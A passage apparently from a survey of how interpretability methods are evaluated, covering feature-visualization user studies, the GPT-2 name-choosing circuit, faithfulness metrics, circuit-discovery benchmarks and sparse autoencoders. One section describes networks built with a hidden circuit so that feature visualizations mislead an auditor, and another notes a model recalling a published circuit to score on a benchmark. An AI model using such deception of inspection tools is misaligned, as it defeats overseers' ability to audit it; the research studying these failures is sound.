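A fixed list of concepts makes the count repeatable, but it also limits what the method can find. InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. Olah and colleagues had not expected these neurons, and realised only afterwards that they can help detect the edges of an object against a blurred background. A list of everyday concepts has no label for this, so Network Dissection would either miss such a neuron or match it to another concept. It could also miss or mismatch a curve detector, even one whose circuit is well understood.

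Another limitation is the cut-off, which keeps only the top 0.5% of responses. It would leave out more than 95% of the positions where a neuron such as 3b:379 fires, since that neuron fires in 11% of cases. Those weaker responses contain most of the evidence that a unit responds to more than one thing. However, Network Dissection applies the same rule to every unit and uses labels made before anyone looked at the network, whereas the 55% figure for 3b:379 comes from one neuron and one labeller.

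### Predicting what excites a neuron

A unit may match a labelled concept even if its visualization is useless to a person looking at it. Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and their colleagues therefore ran experiments on feature visualizations in InceptionV1, published in 2021 as *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They borrowed the design from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people perceive controlled stimuli.

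Participants saw reference images for one unit, some that excited it strongly and some that had the opposite effect. They then had to say which of two new photographs excited the unit more. The references were synthetic images made by Olah's method in one condition and photographs from the dataset in the other. The researchers had intended the dataset photographs as a simple baseline.

| Reference images | Correct with a full set | Correct with a single reference |
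|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82 ± 4% | 65 ± 5% |
| Natural photographs | 92 ± 2% | 73 ± 4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the synthetic images helped, but the photographs helped more. Participants were faster and more confident with the photographs too. This advantage held in most layers, for both experts and laypeople, and whether the researchers chose the units by hand or at random.

A defender of feature visualization could object that the task favours photographs. If the reference photographs show clocks and one of the two new pictures also shows a clock, a participant can choose correctly without knowing that the unit responds to curves. Olah and his colleagues value synthetic images largely because they help distinguish the feature that activates a unit from features that happen to appear with it.

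Zimmermann, Borowski and their colleagues tested this later in 2021, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They asked people which of two square patches in a photograph would change the unit's activation more when covered. Matching similar objects, such as clocks, helps less here because participants have to know which part of the picture matters. People were right 60 ± 3% of the time without reference images and 68 ± 4% with feature visualizations. With other kinds of reference, including ordinary photographs, they scored between 66 and 67%.

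Participants in this user study predict what an intervention will do, which is the kind of prediction the natural-science standard requires. Feature visualization gave them no substantial advantage on the task where its supporters had most reason to expect one. The researchers also tested experts, so lack of training doesn't explain the result. But unlike Cammarata and colleagues, participants couldn't inspect weights or run further tests. The result therefore concerns what people learn from pictures, and is little evidence of whether the full case for curve detectors is correct.

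In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel used a similar task to compare nine networks that differed in size, age and training data. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. They found that neither larger models nor larger datasets improved interpretability. None of the modern networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and some seemed harder.

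Human responses are expensive, so in 2024 Zimmermann, David Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with an automated score. It uses a computer model of how similar two images look to people to test whether the right answer can be picked out by its resemblance to the references. The scores agreed well with the earlier human results, and the researchers also checked them in a new experiment with people. The automated score let them measure the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, and they found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units.

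In this way a user study became a benchmark, much as the Mechanical Turk reviewers' work had led to Network Dissection. The experiments with people came before the proxy, as Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended. But the score has the same limits as the task. It measures how easily someone can recognise by visual resemblance what activates a unit, so it will miss a unit that has a simple, well-understood circuit but is activated most strongly by images that look very different from one another.

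### Whether the network needs its selective neurons

The user studies and Network Dissection both study how individual units respond. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) asked whether such responses matter to how the network functions. They argued that interpretability researchers rely too much on unverified intuition, and cited work by Olah and his colleagues among their examples of single-neuron research.

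They begin by warning that intuitions from simple pictures may fail for a neural network's activations, which occupy a space with very many dimensions. A bell curve in one dimension has most of its mass near the middle, but its equivalent in a thousand dimensions has nearly all its mass in a thin shell at some distance from the centre.

Leavitt and Morcos show how feature visualization can mislead with an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron detects random static. The most probable image of static is plain grey, because grey is the average value of every pixel, but real static almost never looks like that. An optimisation method may therefore produce a grey square for a neuron that in practice responds to static. Leavitt and Morcos add that even a representative picture doesn't show that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of what the network does.

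Their main evidence concerns class selectivity, which measures how much more a neuron responds to one category of image than to the others. A common version is

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ₂ is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 8 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. Morcos and others had found in 2018 that networks with more selective neurons did not perform better on new images, and sometimes did worse. Ablating one selective neuron at a time did no more damage than ablating one that seemed to respond to everything.

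Other experiments gave mixed results. When Amjad and colleagues ablated many neurons together, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial, perhaps because other neurons can compensate for the loss of a single one. In language networks, Dalvi and colleagues found that ablating the neurons most selective for linguistic features did more harm than ablating less selective ones. But when Donnelly and Roegiest removed a "sentiment neuron", the network still detected sentiment almost as well.

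Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation can't show whether a network needs to learn class-selective neurons, because it damages a network that learned to function with the ablated neuron present. In a separate 2020 study, they therefore penalized class selectivity during training. One small image network reached the same accuracy with its selectivity reduced by a factor of 2.5, and another became more than two percentage points more accurate with less selectivity. Learning class-selective neurons is thus largely unnecessary for such networks and sometimes lowers their accuracy.

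Olah listed earlier sceptical results of this kind in his talk and said that disagreement was unsurprising, because machine learning had no tradition of evaluating claims about single neurons. Someone who thinks that curve detectors are real could reply in two ways. First, wheels, cups and snakes all contain curves, so a perfect curve detector might have quite low class selectivity and survive the penalty. Second, a network trained under a penalty may solve its task in a new way, so its success shows what networks can do without, but not how InceptionV1 uses the neurons it has.

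Neither reply shows that the curve detectors matter to the final classification, and *Curve Detectors* mainly establishes what makes them fire. Leavitt and Morcos suggest ablating neurons selective for a feature such as curves and checking whether accuracy falls on images that contain it, such as round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. They also suggest removing directions that represent curves across several neurons, for comparison. If that does more damage, the network relies more on features spread across neurons than on single ones. The experiment with right-facing animals comes closer to what Leavitt and Morcos want, as does later work by Bau and colleagues on image-generating networks, which they praise. In that work, changing certain sets of units controlled whether windows or people appeared in the pictures.

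Leavitt and Morcos appeal to falsifiability in the title of their paper. They also ask for measurements that don't depend on looking at pictures, and for controlled experiments wherever a method is supposed to inform people. They see all three as parts of the same scientific practice.

### Visualizations that can mislead

Huszár's neuron is imaginary, but in 2023 Robert Geirhos, Zimmermann, Been Kim and others built real networks with misleading visualizations, described in *Don't trust your eyes*. Images made by optimization look unlike photographs, so the researchers added a small circuit that distinguishes the two. The unit behaves as usual on photographs, but when the input is an optimized image, the circuit lets another part of the network control the unit. That part responds to a pattern the researchers chose. Anyone who visualizes the unit then sees this pattern, although it plays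 no part in how the network handles photographs.

This matters if a network's supplier has something to hide, for example from an auditor. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, since normal training does not favor such a circuit. The researchers therefore also examined unmanipulated networks and found that these process feature visualizations very differently from natural images. A synthetic image and a natural one can activate the same final unit through different paths, so the synthetic image may reveal little about how the network processes the natural one.

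They also proved that feature visualization alone can give reliable knowledge only about a very small set of functions, which excludes neural networks in general. This is because knowing where a function peaks doesn't determine its values elsewhere, unless something else is known about its shape. Bilodeau and colleagues identified a similar difficulty with saliency maps (Blair Bilodeau worked on both papers).

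Cammarata and colleagues had already recognised that the strongest stimulus might not represent a neuron's normal behaviour, so they examined photographs at every level of activation and drew thousands of artificial curves. A deceptive unit like those Geirhos and colleagues built would fail these tests, because its responses to photographs wouldn't match its visualization. Tracing the incoming weights should also reveal the extra circuit.

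The defence works for the ten curve detectors because researchers spent months studying them. It doesn't extend as easily to neurons whose function someone has judged at a glance. Dataset examples would still expose a crude deception in those neurons, but they wouldn't solve the clock problem, which feature visualization was supposed to solve.

### Which findings conflict

The clearest conflict is over that quick inspection. Cammarata and colleagues call feature visualization strong evidence of what causes a neuron to fire. But participants who saw the visualizations were not clearly better at predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph than participants who saw only natural examples. They should have been if the claim were generally true and people could read the evidence from the images. A defender can still say that the images contain the causal information but people can't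 extract it, which would mean conceding that quick inspection is not enough.

Bau and colleagues ranked ResNet above GoogLeNet by counting the distinct concepts that a layer detects, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues found no modern network easier than GoogLeNet when people had to predict the responses of sampled units. These rankings conflict only if "interpretable" means the same thing in both studies. A network with a hundred clear detectors and nine hundred baffling units could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Neither result shows which network people understand better, because neither study measures whether anyone knows how the units compute their responses.

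The results of Leavitt and Morcos are compatible with the existence of curve detectors, since a neuron can respond to curves for the reasons its weights suggest and still be dispensable. But they conflict with the stronger view that a network needs single, selective neurons to perform well. *Zoom In* doesn't quite commit to that view, because it allows features to be directions across many neurons. The ten neurons in 3b are a favourable case, and the successes there give little guidance on how to find features that are spread across many neurons.

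## A language-model circuit that became a benchmark

Language models are harder to inspect than image networks, where researchers can look at the pictures that activate a neuron. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and UC Berkeley, worked out much of how one language model chooses between two names. *Interpretability in the Wild* compares their detailed study of a single network to biologists' work on model organisms. Other researchers soon began using the same task, and sometimes the same findings, to rank interpretability methods.

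### Mary or John

GPT-2 small is a language model with 117 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Wang and colleagues gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure can find it by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

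The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The researchers subtracted the logit of the wrong name from that of the right one. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At every position in the text, a head gives weights to the earlier positions and copies information from those with large weights, which researchers describe as attending to them. Heads are the parts of the model that move information from one word to another. The circuit that the researchers found contains 26 of the 144 heads, in seven classes:

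| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Pass information about the first "John" on to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | Produce the same signal by attending to "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | At the final "to", pick up the signal and turn the name movers away from "John" (the S stands for subject) |
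| Name mover heads | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy "Mary" if the regular name movers are missing |

The network learns some heads that work against the right answer, which is odd. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative heads make its predictions less confident, which lowers the training loss when it is wrong.

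### Tracing the circuit backwards

The researchers found these heads with a form of activation patching. They first run the network on a corrupted version of the sentence, here with three unrelated names so that no name repeats, and store its activations. They then run it on the original sentence but replace one component's activation with the stored one. If the difference between the logits of the original sentence's two names falls, that component was carrying information that helps to choose between them.

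Wang and colleagues developed a narrower version, path patching, which changes what a head sends to certain later parts of the network and leaves its other connections unchanged. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits and found three heads that strongly supported the right name and two that opposed it. The three supporting heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

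They then looked for what directs these name movers to "Mary" and found the four S-inhibition heads. These send two signals, one about the name "John" and a stronger one about where it first occurs. The researchers guessed that the position signal originates in the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching those heads with activations from sentences with a different position signal produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but keeping their positions had almost no effect.

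To the researchers' surprise, removing all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the eight backup heads took over. They suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers ablated all the heads outside it by replacing each one's activation with its average over sentences that contain three different names. This removes information about which name repeats but keeps whatever is constant across the sentences, such as their grammar.

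The circuit on its own had a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the network's 3.56. This percentage measures the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the network's performance on the task.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. If a network has two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough for the task, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if the researcher removes that one from both the circuit and the network, the circuit fails while the network still performs the task. Wang and colleagues therefore required completeness, meaning that the circuit and the network should perform similarly whenever the same heads are removed from both. The two did perform similarly when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for sets that would make the two differ most, they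 found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the network's original logit difference. They could not interpret most of these sets.

Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary parts. For every head, the researchers found a situation where removing it changed the result by at least 1% of the network's logit difference.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a logit difference within 0.1 of the network's, while the full circuit was off by 0.46, so the simpler one was better on faithfulness alone. But removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete than the full circuit. Both circuits did badly when the heads to remove were chosen by a deliberate search.

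The researchers also used the circuit to find a way to confuse the model. If the model identifies the subject by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" too should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

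The explanation also covers only attention heads. Each layer of GPT-2 small contains a block of ordinary neurons, which the researchers left intact. Ablating all the blocks after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so these blocks must contribute something the circuit does not describe.

### How the score depends on the ablation

Later researchers often include a corrupted baseline when they calculate faithfulness:

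faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(baseline)) / (m(network) − m(baseline))

Here m is the logit difference, and the baseline is the network with every component ablated. Suppose the whole network has a logit difference of 4.0, the circuit 3.3 and the baseline 0.5. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, or 80%. If a second researcher ablates the rest of the network in another way, and the circuit's logit difference is 4.7 with the same baseline, its faithfulness is (4.7 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 1.2, or 120%. Scores above 100% are possible because an ablation can remove parts that were lowering the logit difference, such as negative heads.

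In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured how much such choices matter. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure and scored the name circuit again. Like the original study, they did not subtract a baseline.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the circuit's score |
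|---|---|
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from one corrupted sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore the word positions at which the circuit's heads are supposed to act | Lower |
| Take the average over more corrupted sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Substantially higher |

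The last change can alter the result. In an invented example, a network has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and a circuit has 3 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.25 / 2.5, or 90%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 150%, which average to 112.5%.

The original hypothesis describes connections that act at particular positions. When Miller and colleagues tested the connections at those positions, the median score was well over 100%. Scores varied between sentences. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the network on average but not on many individual sentences.

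Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different explanations. Setting activations to zero removes all the information they carry, including any signal that a name should come next, so it tests an explanation of how the model arrives at "Mary" at all. Replacing them with averages from other sentences about people and names preserves that signal, so it tests an explanation of how the model chooses "Mary" over "John". Miller and colleagues conclude that nobody can say which circuit is best for a set of sentences without specifying the ablation and the metric.

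### Automatic discovery scored against the hand-found circuit

Tracing circuits by hand is slow, so Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the name circuit, and others automated the patching step. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes their algorithm, ACDC. It treats the network as a graph whose edges are the connections between components, and it works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the activation with one from a corrupted input. If the network's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, it deletes the edge. On another task, completing a phrase like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had identified all 68 by hand.

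Conmy and colleagues scored the algorithm against circuits that researchers had found by hand. An edge counts as correct if it is in the hand-found circuit and wrong otherwise. Suppose that circuit contains 4 of a network's 10 edges, and an algorithm selects 5 edges, including 3 from the circuit. Its true-positive rate is 3/4 and its false-positive rate is 2/6. Plotting the two rates at many thresholds gives a curve. The area under the curve is 1 if the method recovers the circuit perfectly, and an area of about 0.5 usually means the method is guessing.

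They compared ACDC with two methods adapted from research on shrinking networks. Subnetwork Probing learns which components it can switch off, and Head Importance Score estimates each component's importance from gradients. These are the areas for the name circuit, whose key has 1,041 edges:

| Ablation and measure of change | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | Head Importance Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted activations, change in all predictions | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
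| Corrupted activations, logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Zeros, change in all predictions | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |

ACDC ranks first in one row and last in another, although every row uses the same network, task and answer key. The methods also never recovered the negative name movers when searching for edges that raise the logit difference, because removing these heads makes the model do better.

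Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the keys probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones. They therefore also measured how well a circuit of a given size reproduced the network's predictions, a test that needs no key. As in the randomisation test for saliency maps, they also applied the methods to reset networks that lacked the trained ability. The two adapted methods still found circuits there in some settings, which suggests that they are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

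Scoring against an answer key can give misleading results even when nobody disputes what the network does. One tiny network, compiled from a written program instead of trained, calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting that edge to zero breaks the network, but replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the edge belongs to the circuit under the first ablation but not the second. Conmy and colleagues ran their methods with replacement activations but scored them against the key for zeros, and the methods appeared to fail. Miller and colleagues used the key for replacement activations and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, and all three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

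### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

By 2025, researchers had many more methods for finding circuits, but their papers often compared them in ways that did not allow general conclusions. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark as a common test. The team included David Bau, a co-creator of Network Dissection. The benchmark has four tasks: choosing the right name, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The team chose the first two because they had been studied extensively, and the other two because they had not. Anyone can submit results to the public leaderboards, which use a hidden test set. For the name task, this set contains names and objects absent from the public data.

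One track is for methods that find circuits. It keeps the name task but evaluates circuits by their faithfulness, not by comparing them with the original 26 heads. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them, and summarises the results in two scores. The first is the area under the faithfulness curve, which is larger for circuits that perform the task well. The second is the distance between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, which is smaller for circuits that behave like the network. Compared with a faithfulness of 1, a faithfulness of 1.2 therefore improves the first score but worsens the second. Mueller and colleagues separated the two scores because earlier researchers had used "faithfulness" for both qualities.

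Patching every edge separately takes too long for large networks. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − original activation) × ∂m/∂(activation)

Like a gradient saliency map, this is accurate only if the output changes at a steady rate. A more precise version, which averages the gradient over several steps as integrated gradients does for pixels, did best overall.

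The table shows some of the results on the name task. The last column is for a network that researchers trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check directly which edges a method recovered.

| Method | GPT-2 small (distance, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (distance, lower is better) | Known circuit (area, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
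| Patching each edge separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, corrupted activations | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with averaged gradients, corrupted activations | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

The best methods clearly beat a random choice, so the benchmark can separate good methods from useless ones. But the methods rank differently from column to column. Patching each edge separately does best on GPT-2 small and worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done worse because they ran this slow method on fewer examples. It also tests edges one at a time, so it can miss the effects of changing several together.

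On GPT-2 small, ablating with corrupted activations gives much better distance scores than ablating with average activations, but recovers the known circuit slightly less well. The benchmark also ablates with corrupted activations when it calculates distance, and Mueller and colleagues say they expected this to favour methods that do the same. Part of the advantage therefore comes from using the same ablation as the benchmark, as Miller and colleagues had warned.

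The benchmark's other track tests methods for locating a particular quantity inside a network, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Suppose a researcher claims to have found where a network stores it. The evaluator runs the network on 17 + 25, which requires carrying a 1, but replaces the value at that location with the one from 30 + 47, which does not. If the claim is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such predictions that are correct.

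The carry was hard to find. Results were no better than chance for Gemma-2 and only slightly encouraging for Llama-3.1, perhaps because these models don't add by carrying. On the other tasks, the best method was usually distributed alignment search, which learns directions in a layer's activations by training them to pass this kind of test. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

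For the name task, this track does rely on the hand-found circuit, since the baseline methods look only inside the four S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues had shown that these heads carry a position signal and a name signal but had not separated the two. Mueller and colleagues found that the best match between heads and signals assigned position to three heads and the name to the fourth, and that directions within the heads fitted better still.

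A competition on the benchmark later that year brought large gains in this second track. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) attributes them to methods that transform activations non-linearly. These methods can find quantities that a single direction would miss, but they may also do part of the computation themselves. Similarly, an unrestricted translation would make any model interpretable under the equation that Barbiero and colleagues proposed.

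### Many circuits for one network

Scoring a method against one circuit assumes there is one correct circuit. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption on small networks. They found many incompatible circuits that explained the same network equally well.

An invented network shows how this can happen. Like the smoke-sensor network, it outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ, but it has a second way of working this out:

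a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

c = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

d = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = ½(a − 2b) + ½(c + d)

Any output above 0.4 counts as "different". Setting c and d to zero leaves a circuit through a and b that outputs ½ when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, so it gets all four cases right. Setting a and b to zero instead gives the same results. The circuit through a and b counts how many inputs are on and checks whether the count is one, while the circuit through c and d subtracts each input from the other. Someone who found only the first circuit would give a false account of what c and d do, and an algorithm that found only the second would score zero against an answer key containing the first.

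The completeness test helps in this case. The network still works after the researcher removes a and b, so something else can do the job, and the researcher can conclude that the network uses both mechanisms. But the test requires checking an enormous number of combinations in a real network, and the name circuit failed the test when researchers searched for difficult combinations.

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination: the available evidence fits more than one theory. Scientists usually respond by looking for an experiment for which the theories predict different results. The choice between equally successful circuits may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or change what a network does, but it matters a great deal for a benchmark, because a method can lose points for finding a circuit that is just as good as the one in the benchmark's answer key.

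### Checking papers by running their code

A benchmark scores methods but doesn't show whether a particular paper's results hold up. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system that checks this. Its AI agents read a paper's plan and report, run its code, try to repeat its results, and test whether the findings hold for a new model or new data. They record a pass or fail for each item on a fixed checklist.

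The team applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents had produced 20 of them, 10 replicating published work and 10 answering open questions, and people had written the other 10. More than 90% of the 30 had at least one reproducibility failure, often because of missing packages or mismatched dimensions in the code, and 80% had a coherence failure, such as a conclusion that went beyond the results.

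Human experts using the same checklists found 87 failures. The system found 67 of them and another 51 that the experts had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of judgments, but versions that could not run the code agreed on only about 45% on average. One report gave a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, while the replication got 0.72. The figures differed because the AI agent behind the report had used only some of the examples.

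The experts were three of the paper's own authors, and each piece of research was checked by only one of them. The system ran three times and recorded a failure if any run reported one, which makes false alarms more likely. The sample included only ten human-written repositories, so the figures are weak evidence of how often published interpretability research fails. Repeating a result also does not establish that its interpretation is right. In the invented network above, a paper about either circuit would pass a replication, even if it claimed to have found the only mechanism.

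### An earlier interpretation as the answer key

The hand-found circuit has some advantages as an answer key. Many separate interventions support its main parts, so a discovery method that misses the name movers is probably doing something wrong. Comparing methods against the circuit also revealed that several of them overlook negative heads, which nobody would have known if researchers had not already found those heads by hand.

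However, the benchmark scores any mistakes in the key as correct answers. If the key omits 50 edges that the network uses, a method that finds them gets 50 false positives. The name circuit almost certainly omits such edges, given its failures of completeness. A key also favours methods that resemble the procedure used to make it, even if a different procedure would be better.

Automated researchers could also score well without examining the network, because the circuit is already published and they may remember it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads and refers to the original study, which it wrongly attributes to Anthropic. Using new names in a hidden test set doesn't prevent this kind of recall, because the heads stay the same.

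Networks with a built-in circuit avoid most of these problems, but they may not resemble normally trained networks. Measuring faithfulness directly needs no answer key, but the score depends on the ablation used, and several different circuits may score well. The hand-found circuit is most useful as a minimum requirement, much as Binder and colleagues accepted the randomisation test for saliency maps as a yes-or-no check but not for ranking methods. A gap as small as that between 0.869 and 0.823 means little when the answer key is uncertain and a different metric reverses the order.

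Researchers have also come to see the task differently. Wang and colleagues chose it as a natural piece of language use with a simple solution, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) says that they introduced it as "a tractable benchmark". On its own prompts, the paper reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues give 92% for the same model. The original study gives 99.3%, but this is only how often the model ranked the right name above the wrong one. Papers on the name task may therefore use different prompts and scoring rules, and their figures are not directly comparable.

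## Sparse autoencoders and the disputed meaning of "feature"

The name circuit includes only attention heads, not the blocks of ordinary neurons in each layer. Researchers who tried to interpret such neurons one at a time repeatedly found polysemantic ones, which respond to several unrelated things. In a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers hoped to separate such mixtures into distinct features with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. For about two years, sparse autoencoders were the closest thing mechanistic interpretability had to a shared method.

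### Three features in two dimensions

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons that superposition would explain. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

Take a layer with two neurons, whose activations can be negative as well as positive, and three features. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so the network spaces the three directions evenly around a circle:

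A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later neuron can read off each feature's strength along its direction, turning negative sums into zero.

| Features present | Activations | Sums for A, B, C | After max(0, …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

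The network recovers a feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When two occur together, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000, so the network can represent a third feature with little loss of accuracy. But this makes the network harder to interpret, because the first neuron's activation changes with all three features. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained very small networks and found that they arranged rare features in regular shapes like this one.

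Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network with two neurons has only two features, with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, yet each neuron responds to both. Rotating the axes would give each feature its own neuron, but no rotation can do that for three features in two dimensions. Researchers therefore looked for a method that could find more directions than there are neurons.

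### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes in the activations x of one layer, turns them into a longer list of numbers f, and tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = max(0, E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are constants. Each column of D is a direction in the layer's activations, so in the second equation, x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by one of the numbers in f. Many researchers call these numbers latents, a name that leaves open whether they are features.

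The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. Any set of directions that covers the whole space could minimise this term alone. The second term penalises using many latents at once by adding them up, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. The researcher fixes the length of every column of D at 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by halving every latent and doubling every direction, without changing the reconstruction.

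The triangle shows why the penalty helps. If one column of D points in the direction of feature B, a single latent of strength 1 rebuilds the activations (−0.5, 0.87), with a penalty of λ. If the columns only point along the two neurons' axes, rebuilding them takes latents of 0.5 and 0.87, with a penalty of 1.37λ. Over many inputs, training therefore favours the three directions the network used.

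The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate features. With λ = 0.2, representing a feature of strength 1 exactly adds 0.2 to the loss, while a latent of 0.9 adds 0.18 plus a squared error of 0.01, or 0.19. Training therefore settles on 0.9, which is a tenth too low. Later versions avoid this by keeping only the k strongest latents or by using a threshold, but researchers still have to choose k or the threshold, the number of latents and the training text. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a rap about interpretability, calls the guiding intuition clear and precise but reads one line as a jibe that training autoencoders is more art than science.

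The loss does not measure whether a latent makes sense to people or whether the network uses it. Researchers hoped that sparsity would produce latents with both properties.

### Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge

The first results were encouraging. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and mostly discussed a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Separate latents responded to Arabic script, DNA sequences, legal language and base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. A rater scored neurons and latents from 0 to 14 on how well a hypothesis explained them, without knowing which were which. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis. When the researchers held the base64 latent at a high value, the model wrote base64.

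In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model used in real products. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, one of which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. For a day, the company let the public talk to a version of Claude with that latent's direction added at every word, and this version brought every conversation round to the bridge (Lee, 2024, *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*). Other latents responded to deception, bioweapons and racism, though Anthropic cautioned that representing lies is different from telling them.

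These demonstrations showed both that people could recognise what a latent responded to and that changing it changed the output in the expected way. Earlier work on neurons had often kept these two kinds of evidence separate. Google DeepMind then published hundreds of trained autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, so a student without much computing power could start from the same dictionaries as a large laboratory.

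### Dictionaries with no natural size

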